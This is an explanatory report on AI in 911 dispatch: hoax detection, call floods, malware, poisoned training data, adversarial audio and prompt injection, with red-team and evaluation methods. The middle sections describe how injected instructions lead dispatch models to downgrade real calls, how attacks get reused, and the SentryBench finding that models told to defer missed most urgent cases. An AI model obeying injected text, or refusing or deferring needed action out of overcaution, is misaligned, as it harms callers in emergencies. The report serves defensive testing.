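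### Five hoaxes among 200,000 calls

Hoaxes are so rare that most of the calls flagged by even a very good detector would be genuine. Suppose a centre takes 200,000 calls a year, of which five are hoaxes, the top of the survey's most common range, and uses a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Both rates are invented, and more favourable than any a supplier has shown for emergency calls.

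| Calls screened | Specificity | Genuine calls flagged | Hoaxes flagged | Share of flags that are hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 | 99% | about 2,000 | 4 or 5 | 0.2% |
| 500 reports of extreme violence | 99% | about 5 | 4 or 5 | 48% |
| 500 reports of extreme violence | 90% | about 50 | 4 or 5 | 8% |

If the detector screens every call, only about one flag in 445 is a hoax, and operators would soon learn to ignore the flags. If it screens only the 500 reports of extreme violence, nearly half of its flags are correct, assuming that all five hoaxes are among those reports. The same detector gives more reliable flags because the base rate of hoaxes is one in 100 among these reports, compared with one in 40,000 among all calls.

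The last row is included because specificity may fall when the detector screens only violent reports. A call about a stray dog is easy to clear, but a genuine whispered report of a gunman resembles the swatting calls that the detector was trained to flag. A supplier's measurement of 99% on ordinary calls therefore does not show that the detector would reach 99% on violent reports.

Even in the middle row, police could not safely wait to confirm every flagged call before responding. Waiting would avoid four or five unnecessary armed responses a year, but officers would arrive late at about five real attacks. If delaying help at a real attack does 20 times as much harm as sending armed officers to a hoax, waiting would make sense only when more than 95% of flagged calls were hoaxes. That would require a specificity of about 99.95% on violent reports.

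No single centre could verify that the detector clears 99.95% of genuine violent calls. Testers could be reasonably confident of that rate only after the detector had cleared about 6,600 such calls without an error, and this centre would need 13 years to collect them.

### What operators may do with a flag

A flag can still be useful if it changes how officers approach the address. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, advises operators with doubts about a call to send help anyway and tell the responders what is uncertain. Officers who know a report is unconfirmed can stop short of the house, look for signs of violence and be more cautious about breaking down the door.

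The wording of a flag matters because about half of the flagged calls in the better case are real. An officer who hears "probable hoax" may walk up to a house with a gunman inside. Passing on the facts behind the flag is safer, for example "One caller, on the non-emergency line, and nobody at the address has answered the phone." An unflagged call may still be a hoax, since the detector in the example would miss one about every two years.

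A flag can also prompt a second check while units are on the way. The operator can ring the school office or the home on a number already on file, because the number on the screen may be fake. CISA suggests that centres identify likely targets in advance, agree a code word with them, and record it in CAD. Cameras may also help. VOLT AI says its system detected no weapon in the area of the supposed shooting at Chattanooga, and calls this "negative evidence". This is one example from a company selling the product, and a camera cannot rule out a gunman in a room it does not cover.

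None of these checks is conclusive. A resident who says everything is fine may be speaking at gunpoint, and a receptionist may not know what is happening elsewhere in the building. A frightened person may forget the code word, and a neighbour would not know it. The alliance recommends checking with schools and companies before deploying a heavily armed force. This is sensible only if patrol officers are already on their way while the calls are made.

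A flag should therefore never hold back a response, lower a call's priority or send the caller to a slower queue. DILG's *Unified 911 Now Blocks AI and Robo Prank Calls*, an announcement from the Philippine interior department, however, describes a national system that blocks calls it judges to be AI-generated and automatically gives lower priority to numbers with a history of prank reports. The department says prank and abandoned calls have fallen by 98.3% since the system launched in September 2025, but it gives no figure for genuine calls blocked or delayed by the system.

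There is a good case for some filtering because pranks, unlike a few swatting calls a year, can tie up operators all day and keep genuine callers waiting. But abandoned calls include people who gave up, so faster answering could account for part of the fall. The penalty on phone numbers could also be abused. If the system relies on the displayed number, a hoaxer could make prank calls that appear to come from a victim's phone, and the victim's next emergency call would start with lower priority. Blocking synthetic voices would shut out people who need a speech device to talk. A safer filter would send suspicious calls to a person quickly, and testers should include callers whose numbers have been faked and callers who use speech devices.

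### Hoax detectors on sale

At least one American company, AikiTech, sells a swatting detector. Its *Real-Time Swatting Detection for 911 Centers* describes how the product analyses a call's live transcript and metadata. The product gives operators an assessment and the reasons for it, including any signs that the emergency is real. AikiTech says it does not route calls, delay dispatch or decide on the response, so the design stays within the limits above.

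There is little published evidence that AikiTech's product works. The company has tested it on synthetic scenarios and publicly available emergency calls, and demonstrated it at two industry conferences in 2026. Invented hoaxes may contain the clues that the developers expected, which would make them easier to detect than real ones. In its company profile, AikiTech says it has "validated" the classifier, but gives no sensitivity, specificity or number of calls. The company also advertises a security audit, but the audit covers data protection, not the accuracy of the product's flags.

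Other companies sell software that detects synthetic speech in general. GSMA Foundry's *Hiya* reports over 99% accuracy for a tool that protects phone customers from scams. Biometric Update's *Pindrop introduces voice deepfake detection tool, tracks down Harris spoof source* reports a claimed 99% accuracy for software that checks audio files. Neither figure comes from emergency calls, where people shout over sirens and bad connections. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when hoaxes are this rare. Detecting synthetic speech doesn't establish that a call is a hoax, since a hoaxer can use their own voice and a genuine caller can use a synthetic one.

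AikiTech offers centres a free evaluation on their own past hoaxes and genuine calls, without connecting the product to live lines. The offer is worth accepting, but one centre's hoaxes are too few to measure sensitivity. A detector that catches only 55% of hoaxes would catch all of them in a sample of five about one time in 20. Several centres would need to pool their recordings to get a useful estimate.

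Genuine calls about violence are much easier to find than hoaxes, and the invented centre has 495 from one year. The evaluation should include all of them, especially calls from children, people in hiding and people speaking a second language. If the detector flags 50 of these genuine calls, the centre will know before buying it that about nine in ten flags would be on calls where someone needs the police.

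## Attacks on the software and the phone lines

Hoax callers try to deceive the operator, but other attackers target the phone lines, the dispatch software and its data, and now the AI model. Malicious software and floods of calls have already disrupted dispatch centres, while most of the evidence about attacks on AI comes from laboratories.

| Target | What the attacker does | Resulting dispatch error | Evidence |
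|---|---|---|---|
| Phone lines | Fills them with calls | A real caller waits or hears a busy signal | Has happened on a small scale; researchers have simulated a statewide attack |
| Dispatch software | Infects it or its supplier | Operators lose records and proposed assignments | Has happened |
| Location data | Hides or fakes a phone's identity or position | Help goes to the wrong place | Researchers hid identities on a test network; the wrong dispatch is an inference |
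| Training data | Plants false examples | The model learns to miss some emergencies | Inference only |
| Speech and sound recognition | Alters the audio | The transcript is wrong, or an alert is missing | Research, but not on emergency lines |
| Language model | Puts instructions in a call, text or image | The model downgrades a real call or takes a needless action | Research with text in simulated dispatch; for voice and images, research outside dispatch |

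### Call floods

A call flood takes no technical skill. KIRO 7's *Man accused of calling King County 911 nearly 1,400 times* (2026) describes a man in Washington state who allegedly made that many calls in three days over a civil court case, about 800 before a warning and at least 600 after it. That averages 19 calls an hour. If each took a minute to handle, they would have taken up about a third of one call-taker's time, day and night. A large centre can absorb this, but a night shift of two people would struggle. *Colo. Man Accused of Calling 911 Nearly 300 Times Arrested After Standoff* (2026) reports a smaller case in Colorado Springs.

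For *9-1-1 DDoS*, Guri, Mirsky and Elovici (2016) built malicious phone software, tested it on a small cellular network, and simulated its effect on a model of the American 911 system. They found that fewer than 6,000 infected phones could block emergency calls across a state such as North Carolina for days. Only a limited number of lines connect the public phone network to the local 911 switch, and the switch to each dispatch centre. Once those lines are full, a new caller goes to a backup centre or hears a busy signal.

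Blocking the infected phones is difficult because US rules require mobile companies to pass on every 911 call, even from a phone with no subscription. A block would also cut off the phone's owner, who may not know it is infected and may need an ambulance. The simulation is ten years old, and many centres have since moved to internet-based networks. A manager at Intrado, which supplies 911 technology, argues in Contact Center Pipeline's *9-1-1 at Risk* that these networks give attackers more channels than the old phone lines did, but cites no figures on incidents.

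An AI assistant that answers hundreds of calls at once could absorb much of a flood of false calls. But the AI agents in New Orleans and Seoul take calls when operators are busy, so an attacker who fills the lines could divert genuine callers from human operators to software. Nobody has reported such an attack, but testers should check how the AI performs when every operator is busy.

The simplest defence is a limit on calls from each source. If a phone already has a call in progress or has just made several, its next call can join the queue behind callers who have not yet spoken to anyone. That would have contained the King County calls. The limit should move calls back in the queue but never block them, because some people ring back when a patient gets worse. It would not stop thousands of infected phones, especially if they changed their identity before each call, as the phones Guri and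 colleagues built could do. Some 911 switches also reserve lines for landline calls, so a rush of mobile calls cannot block landline callers.

### Malware and supplier outages

At about 5:45 a.m. on 7 August 2026, malicious software infected systems that support 911 routing and dispatch in Suisun City, California. The city's network shuts down automatically when it detects an intruder. Dispatchers moved to the county's centre, and emergency calls continued, according to TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026). Three days later the city's systems were still offline, and officials had not identified the software as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

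A problem at one supplier can affect many agencies at once. Late on 16 November 2026, CrossWind Technologies warned Vermont of a possible security incident in Valcour, its dispatch and records system. Nearly all of the state's police agencies use Valcour, as do many fire and ambulance services (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont*). The state took it offline the next morning, and it was still down on 4 December (Solsaa, 2026, *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*). Calls to 911 still got through. Brattleboro's police chief said that the outage did not slow responses, but that officers arrived knowing less about the people and the situation, which made the work more dangerous.

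In both places, the defenders switched the system off themselves. Vermont did so before anyone had confirmed a break-in, and two days later officials still had not said whether there had been one. A centre should therefore expect to lose its software for weeks even if a break-in is only suspected, and have a manual method ready.

Separate networks limit the damage from an attack. When ransomware shut down the main city network in Fort Scott, Kansas, in 2026, the public safety systems stayed online because the city had isolated them (Topping, *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*, 2026). In Nebraska that October, a cyber incident disrupted city and county phones while 911 kept working (Topping, *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones*, 2026). In Oakland, California, the same month, the dispatch centre's CAD froze and its phone lines and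 internet connection failed, so staff rerouted calls. Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026) describes a technical fault, not an attack, but a backup that used the same connection would have failed whatever the cause.

Decision support adds a less visible problem because it may keep running after CAD has stopped. If the list of open crashes froze, for example, the New Orleans agent could keep asking about crashes that crews had already cleared. Testers should cut the connection between CAD and the AI and check that the AI stops and warns operators instead of using old data.

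### False locations and poisoned training calls

The American 911 network, as Guri and colleagues describe it, uses an identifier from the phone to choose a dispatch centre and look up the caller's details in a shared database. If the phone has no service, the operator may see only zeros or the handset's serial number, and the location can be inaccurate. On their test network, the researchers showed that malicious software could hide or change a phone's identifiers. It is reasonable to infer that this could send a crew to the wrong address, but they did not demonstrate it.

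Swatters already fake phone numbers, but a false location can do more harm when software acts on it, as the New Orleans agent does. An attacker who falsifies their own phone's location mainly affects their own call. Corrupting the shared database would be much worse because it could misdirect other people's calls.

According to Contact Center Pipeline, call-handling software can compare the address a caller gives with the network's location data. A mismatch should prompt the operator to ask for the address again, but it should never lower the call's priority, because many people call about a relative in another town and a smartphone's first reported position is often imprecise.

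An attacker could corrupt a model before anyone uses it by poisoning its training calls, which are recordings with labels such as "cardiac arrest" or "no emergency". If the attacker changed enough labels, or added enough false calls, the model could learn to treat some real emergencies as routine. This risk is inferred from how models learn, not from a known incident at a dispatch centre. Hoax callers can add recordings to a centre's archive, but changing labels usually requires access to its records, which an attacker might gain by breaking into a records supplier. A centre can protect itself by checking labels against hospital or police outcomes, and by testing every retrained model on a set of calls that neither the supplier nor an intruder can edit.

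### Misleading audio

Small changes to a sound can make software transcribe words that a listener would not hear. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers played 100 altered English sentences through a loudspeaker, re-recorded them on smartphones and transcribed them with software. The word error rate, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly, was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered sentences played in the same way. On an emergency call, such errors could put the wrong street in the record or prevent a keyword alert. An operator listening to the call would still hear the right words, so the danger is greatest when software acts on the transcript alone.

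A conventional phone call carries less sound than a recording does. It samples the voice 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4 kHz, and compression removes more. Researchers have studied such losses as a possible defence, with mixed results:

| Study | What happened to the altered audio | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) | Reduced to 8,000 samples a second | 13.0% to 43.5%, depending on the model |
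| *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) | Reduced to 8,000 samples a second | About 74%, against software that classifies sounds |
| Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* | Compressed with Opus, a format for internet calls | 85.5% on average at moderate quality |
| *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) | Recorded on an iPhone, then cleaned with noise reduction | 0% |

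Roh and colleagues' result is the most worrying for phone calls, because 88.4% of the energy in their alterations lay below 4 kHz, where a phone line would preserve it. But the attack's success rate depended heavily on compression. Against a simulated bank's voice agent, it fell from 82% without compression to 36% at the lowest Opus quality, and after a different kind of compression the attack almost always failed against two of the three models. The audio also stayed digital throughout, with no loudspeaker, street noise or bad reception. Phone quality probably weakens such attacks, but none of these experiments tested a complete emergency call, so a supplier cannot assume that it stops them.

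Roh and colleagues also needed a full copy of the model they were attacking, and their alterations did not work on the other models. An attacker can get that copy if the supplier builds on a freely downloadable model. The sound-classifier attack in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* also worked on a system that shared none of the attacked model's parameters, even after the audio was played outdoors, so keeping a model secret is not a complete defence. This matters for assistants like the one in Salem, Oregon, which transfers a caller to a person when it detects a gunshot.

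Altered audio is most useful for attacking someone else's call, because attackers making their own calls can simply lie. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, noise from one person's laptop disrupted the transcription of another person speaking into an iPhone nearby. Ordinary noise reduction defeated the recorded attacks, but it may also remove quiet speech or a patient's breathing, so testers should check how it affects genuine calls.

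### Prompt injection by voice, text or image

Prompt injection is a simpler way to attack a language model. The attacker hides instructions to the model in a call, text or document. This works because the model receives its real instructions and the outside material together and cannot reliably tell them apart, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains. The attacker may speak to an AI call-taker, or leave the words in something the model will read later, such as a photo or the notes of an earlier call. If the model can take actions, the injected words may change which action it takes and the details of that action.

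Poor sound quality offers little protection against spoken injections. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) points out that these attacks succeed because speech recognition transcribes them accurately. They can therefore work on any phone line clear enough for a caller to report a fire. An operator who is listening would usually notice the odd words, but *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in audio made AI agents take harmful actions without the user noticing.

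*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) came closest to testing this in a dispatch centre. Three language models were given simulated tools for sending units, issuing public alerts, searching people's records and passing a case to a person. The models read real emergency transcripts and disaster messages, some with attack text added. Without defences, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and never against GPT-5.

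The models did much worse on urgent cases that contained no attack, failing to take the necessary action in 37.5% to 62.5% of them. When Yusuf and colleagues told the models to pass a case to a person instead of acting if in doubt, Haiku missed 65% of urgent cases and the other two missed all of them. The instruction lowered the attack success rate by at most 3.7 percentage points. These overcautious models would have appeared very safe in a test that counted only successful attacks.

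Some of these percentages are based on few cases. For Sonnet and GPT-5, "all" means only eight or nine urgent cases. GPT-5 resisted every attack that reached it, but only about 16 did, because the cloud provider's content filter blocked the rest. A model that failed on one attack in six would still resist 16 in a row about 5% of the time. The filter also caused harm, since counting its blocks raised the share of urgent cases missed with GPT-5 from 62.5% to 66.7%.

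A more selective defence worked better. It checked incoming text for signs of manipulation and, if it found any, sent the model's proposed action to a person for approval. With this defence, no attack succeeded against Haiku or GPT-5, but one succeeded against Sonnet because its wording matched none of the patterns the defence checked for. The models missed between 35.0% and 44.4% of urgent cases, no more than before. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tests used only text, and a spoken version would add transcription errors, which Yusuf and colleagues did not measure.

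The evidence on attacks through images comes from outside dispatch. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers placed instructions where an AI agent would read them. Attackers succeeded in 3.13% of attempts against agents that worked from pictures of a screen. A centre that lets AI read callers' photos should assume that words in a photo can influence the AI.

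### Why average accuracy says little

A system's average accuracy on ordinary calls doesn't show how well it will withstand an attacker, who looks for the calls it handles worst. In one competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

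A rate of 0.5% sounds low until someone keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 1,000. The man in King County allegedly made more than 1,000 calls in three days. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance, which is a fair approximation here because successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts. An attacker would probably need more attempts by phone than in the competition, where competitors could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger.

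Attackers can reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the more resistant Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. An attack that took hundreds of attempts to discover might then succeed on half of all calls. One template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

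Dispatch centres with the same supplier can share the same flaw. If 100 centres use one assistant with the same model and instructions, an attacker can practise on the non-emergency line of one centre and then use the same attack on the other 99. Each centre might have measured 99% accuracy on its own recordings, but those tests would not have revealed the flaw.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

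No test will find every attack, so the safest design limits the harm that a successful attack can cause. The part of the system that processes callers' words should be able to draft notes and suggest a priority, while a separate program with fixed rules controls what happens next. That program can let the AI raise a call's priority or immediately transfer the call to a person. Only an operator should be able to lower a priority, merge two incidents, send a unit or close a call. Searches of personal records should cover only the people and address in the current incident.

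Testers should look at the effects of these permissions as well as their names. The New Orleans agent cannot end a call, but an attack or a fault that made it tell the wrong caller that they may hang up would have much the same result.

Callers also need a way to reach a person that does not depend on the AI. A spoken request, like the one in Salem, may fail if the assistant has to recognise it, because the assistant may have crashed or be following an attacker's instructions. A key press that the phone system handles would still work. For callers who cannot press a key, the phone system could transfer any call that has stayed with the AI for more than about a minute.

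These safeguards create work for operators, which an attacker can exploit. Someone who found that a certain phrase always triggers a transfer could use it to flood operators with calls. Suspicious calls should still reach a person, but the limits per source should apply to them too.

### The red-team test

A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. It should include security specialists who do not work for the supplier and experienced operators who know which errors would hurt a patient. It should also have several members, because in the competition each of the four most widely applicable templates came from a single person, and a smaller group could easily have missed one.

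Software can increase the number of attacks used in testing. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes an automated attacker that works only through conversation. It identifies what the target can do, attacks it, and then reviews and classifies the results. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), a security team turned 808 starting prompts into about 15,000 attacks, and also ran conversations of up to 20 turns in which one model attacked and another judged the outcome. In dispatch testing, people should check the judging model's decisions, because it may rate a small change to an address as minor when it is a serious failure.

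The testing team should first attack using only what any outsider has, such as a phone, the public numbers and the supplier's advertising. It should then attack again with the model's instructions, the technical documents and, if possible, a copy of the model, since an attacker could get these from former staff or leaked files. Both rounds should run on an isolated copy of the dispatch system that cannot send units or alter real records. Tests that flood the system with calls need separate phone lines, because even a short mistake on live lines could block a real caller.

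Testing has no natural stopping point, since attacks in the competition kept succeeding at a steady rate. Against several models, the rate rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because attackers had found a technique they could reuse. A sensible minimum for a system that talks to callers would be two weeks of testing by people and 10,000 automated attempts. If none of the 10,000 succeeded, testers could be 95% confident that the success rate for attacks of that kind was below 0.03%, but they would know little about other kinds.

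The centre should write down what counts as failure before the test begins:

| Failure | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The system downgrades, closes or delays a real call | An injected instruction marks a cardiac arrest as resolved | No launch until the supplier fixes it and the team has attacked the fix |
| The system misleads an operator | The transcript shows a different address from the one the caller gave | No launch if the operator would probably act on it |
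| The system becomes unavailable | A flood or strange input freezes the assistant, and callers hear silence | No launch unless calls reach a person automatically |
| The system takes a needless action | It sends a unit, issues an alert or reveals someone's records | No launch if it can do this without an operator's approval |

The team should repeat every successful attack about 20 times. The system fails even if an attack works only once in 20 tries, because an attacker can ring 20 times. The team should also test each new defence on genuine urgent calls. A frightened caller may say, "Forget what I just told you, he's stopped breathing." A filter that flags this as an injection and delays the call has failed as badly as one that lets an attack through.

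A centre should repeat the full test before launch, whenever the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its permissions, and whenever callers gain a new channel such as photos. Fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to refresh theirs every quarter. A centre could rerun its saved attacks every three months and bring back the human team once a year, or immediately after an attack on another customer of the same supplier. Centres that share a supplier can split the cost of testing the model, but each has to test its own phone routing, CAD connection and transfers to operators. The contract should require the supplier to tell every customer about a serious flaw within a day, because an attacker who finds it at one centre can call another and try it there.

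## Testing on recorded and simulated calls

A centre can measure how often a system makes mistakes on ordinary calls by running it on recordings of past calls, comparing its output with what really happened, and checking the error rates against the centre's written limits. A red team's results do not show these rates, because the team looks for the system's worst failures. Testing on recordings puts no caller at risk, but the results depend heavily on which calls the testers choose and how they establish what happened.

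### Choosing the calls

The main sample should contain every call from a continuous period, or a random selection of them, including calls that are awkward to analyse. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, tested a program that checks calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline for signs of stroke. In the main test, the program found 63.0% of strokes and call-takers found 52.7%. That test left out 231,009 calls because the call-takers had not entered a diagnostic category, so there was no human decision to compare. Those calls included 679 of that year's 1,436 strokes, and the program found only 48.3% of those 679. Across both groups, it found about 56% of strokes.

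Test results can also look too good if they leave out downtime. The cardiac arrest program that Blomberg and colleagues tested in Copenhagen was down for about a quarter of the 226,130 calls received during the trial. Its sensitivity of 85.0% covers only the calls it processed. If every arrest during the downtime counts as a miss, sensitivity falls to about 64%. A test report should give both figures, because the lower one is closer to what callers would experience.

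Some calls may be missing from a test for legal or ethical reasons. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a program for detecting stroke in Bergen, Norway. On an ethics committee's recommendation, the study left out patients under 18 and calls about childbirth, pregnancy, gynaecology and psychiatry. The exclusions may have been justified, but the test gives no evidence of how the program would handle those calls.

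An ordinary month may contain few of the calls most likely to cause errors, so testers also need a set of hard cases. They should report the results for this set separately, because adding hard cases to the main sample would distort the error rates.

| Hard case | Where to find it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped call | Calls that ended early, and complete recordings cut after 5, 15 and 30 seconds | Whether the incident stays open and a person rings back |
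| Noisy call | Calls from roadsides and parties, and clear recordings with noise added | Whether the address survives and the system still raises the alert |
| Call in another language, or several | Calls that used an interpreter, and calls that staff remember as difficult | Misses and false alarms in each language |
| Surge | Every call from a storm or New Year's Eve, replayed at its original pace | Late output, and calls the system never processed |
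| Misleading description | Confirmed emergencies that operators or the system missed | Whether the system recovers when the caller adds a detail |

Callers often give misleading descriptions of cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) examined the Copenhagen program's errors in *When the machine is wrong*. In 31% of the arrests the program missed, the caller described a completely different condition. In 28% the caller said the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. Some false alarms were also understandable, since 13% concerned people who had clearly been dead for some time.

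A caller's statement that the patient is breathing is weak evidence against cardiac arrest. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* examined calls that operators had dispatched as cardiac arrests. Among those in which the caller had said the patient was breathing, 69% were real arrests. The operators had probably responded to something else the caller said. The study left out calls that operators had not treated as arrests, so the 69% does not apply to all callers who report breathing. It still shows why the test set needs calls in which the caller says that a patient in arrest is breathing.

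### Establishing what really happened

Testers need to know the true outcome of each call, and the code that the call handler chose is a poor substitute. *Ambulance service call handler and clinician identification of stroke* compared codes from North East Ambulance Service in England with a national stroke audit. Call handlers gave the stroke code to 1,047 calls, and 134 of those patients had a stroke recorded in the audit. The code caught only 51.5% of confirmed strokes and missed about 126. If testers treated the code as the truth, a program that copied every call handler's mistake would score 100%, while a perfect program would appear to miss 913 strokes and raise about 126 false alarms.

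For medical calls, the outcome should come from a hospital, a disease registry or the crew's record, and its definition has to cover timing. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, an English study, counted an arrest only if the ambulance service or hospital diagnosed it and it happened before the crew arrived. Without the timing condition, a patient who talked throughout the call and collapsed in front of the paramedics would count as a missed arrest. The researchers who listened to the recordings did not know how the study had classified each call, so the outcome could not influence how they interpreted what they heard.

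Police and fire calls rarely have a registry, so testers must rely on what crews found at the scene. This is less certain, because a fight may be over before officers arrive. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of others. As with gunshot alerts, testers should keep an "unconfirmed" label and calculate the error rates twice, once counting those calls as real incidents and once counting them as not.

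The most dangerous misses may leave no record from the scene. If an operator wrongly gives a call low priority, responders may never visit the patient. In the North East study, 99% of calls in the two least urgent categories were handled remotely. Testers should therefore search hospital admissions, deaths and repeat calls for several days after each low-priority call. Otherwise they may count the low priority as correct even when the patient died at home.

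Recorded calls can also contain signs that the call-taker already suspected something serious, and an alert based on those signs adds little. The word that most strongly led the Copenhagen stroke program to predict a stroke was "ambulance", which appeared in 1,680 of the 1,897 calls it flagged. Ambulances are unusual on that helpline, so Wenstrup and colleagues suggest that the program had partly learned to mimic call-takers who already had such suspicions.

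Testers should play each recording in real time and note the second at which an alert appears. They should also cut the recording just before the operator's decision and check whether the program still raises the alert. In one study reviewed by Lee and colleagues, software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers, which leaves 22 seconds in which an alert might help.

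### Holding calls back

A model can do well on the calls used to build it by memorizing their details, so testers hold back calls that nobody used to build the model, choose its settings or adjust its threshold. Calls about the same incident must either all be held back or all be used for development. Otherwise, the model could be trained on one caller's report of a crash and tested on another caller's report of the same crash.

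Iversen and colleagues used cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it only on the others. This makes good use of a small collection, but all the calls came from one centre. The stroke calls also accidentally differed from the others by year. Bergen deletes recordings after three years, so the researchers had to combine what was available. About half of the stroke calls came from 2019 and half from 2022, but every call without a stroke came from 2022. A model could score well partly by recognising the year, for example because callers in 2019 never mentioned covid.

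Testing a program on calls made after those it was trained on is harder and more realistic. Wenstrup and colleagues trained their program on calls from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on calls from 2021. Results on recordings can be close to results on live calls at the same centre. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest program had a sensitivity of 84.1% in an earlier test on recordings and 85.0% on live calls, with almost identical specificity.

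Neither result shows what would happen in another city, where callers have different accents and operators ask different questions. External validation means testing a finished model on data independent of its development, such as calls from another centre. A centre that buys a system can do this with its own recordings, provided the supplier has never had them. Public recordings of famous 911 calls are less useful for testing a language model because its training data may have included them.

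The centre should divide its recordings into an older set and a newer set. It can use the older set to choose the threshold and work with the supplier to fix problems, then run the final test once on the newer set. If the system fails and the supplier changes it after seeing those calls, the next test needs new calls. A centre that deletes old recordings should start saving them, with the necessary legal permission, well before it chooses a supplier.

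### How many calls a test needs

The number of real emergencies in the sample matters far more than the total number of calls. Suppose a system misses none of n emergencies. The highest miss rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no misses. For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, a shortcut that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons. With no misses in 300 arrests, the upper limit is about 1%. At Copenhagen's base rate of 0.66%, collecting 300 arrests takes some 46,000 calls, or about four months. A centre with 20,000 calls a year and the same base rate would need more than two years.

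No current program is likely to recognise 300 cardiac arrests in a row. At its measured sensitivity, Copenhagen's program would miss about 45 of them. The 3/n rule is more useful for failures that should almost never happen, such as an assistant losing a call while transferring it to a person. A single failure in 300 attempts raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

For sensitivity, testers usually want an estimate with a known margin of error. If they expect a sensitivity Se and want to be within d of the true value 95% of the time, they need about

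n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

emergencies. For a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03², or about 544 arrests.

| Aim | Arrests needed | Calls at Copenhagen's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, with no misses | 300 | 46,000 |
| 85% sensitivity, within 10 points | 49 | 7,500 |
| 85% sensitivity, within 5 points | 196 | 30,000 |
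| 85% sensitivity, within 3 points | 544 | 83,000 |
| 85% sensitivity, within 1 point | 4,898 | 746,000 |

The acceptable margin of error depends on the sensitivity a centre requires. If a centre requires 80% and the system scores 85% on 544 cardiac arrests, the true figure is probably between 82% and 88%, so the system passes. The same score on 100 arrests gives a range of 78% to 92%, so the true figure could be below 80%. Small centres can pool their recordings, as long as they also report each centre's results.

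Testers can save work by taking every known emergency from several years and a random sample of the other calls. About 10,000 calls without a cardiac arrest are enough to estimate a specificity of 97.4% to within 0.3 points. But such a sample overstates the positive predictive value, because emergencies make up a larger share of it than of all calls. In Bergen, 23% of the patients in the sample had a stroke, and slightly more than half of the program's alerts were correct. The centre takes about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year and was the first service to assess roughly 415 stroke patients a year. At that base rate, with the program's sensitivity of 81.0% and specificity of 79.6%, only about 3% of its alerts would be correct.

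Tests should count the calls that operators got wrong separately, because an advisory program can help only where the operator would otherwise make a mistake. The study by Iversen and colleagues included only 14 strokes that operators had missed. The program caught nine of them, or 64%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

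Checking calibration takes still more data. Testers group calls with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share that were real emergencies. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated testing a perfectly calibrated hospital model on samples of 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients whose predicted risk was below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0% to about 30% by chance. A common rule of thumb is to include 100 or 200 events, but Riley and colleagues calculated that testing this model required 408. The number differs between dispatch systems, so testers should calculate it from the expected scores.

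At a minimum, scores near the alert threshold need to be accurate. Suppose an alert appears at a 2% probability of cardiac arrest, and 1,000 test calls score very close to 2%. If the scores are accurate, about 20 of those calls should be arrests, though chance would usually produce between 12 and 29. Finding five or 100 would reveal a serious problem, but the test could not distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 2.5%. If the sample contains extra emergencies, testers first have to weight the calls to restore their normal proportions.

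### What published tests have covered

Lee and colleagues searched six databases for studies of AI in emergency medical dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. They screened 527 records and found 18 studies that met their criteria. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data from the same source. None of the 11 included independent external validation or a calibration check, and all had a high risk of bias. Of the other seven, two re-examined a cardiac arrest program already in use, three used simulated calls or written scenarios, and two were randomised trials with working operators.

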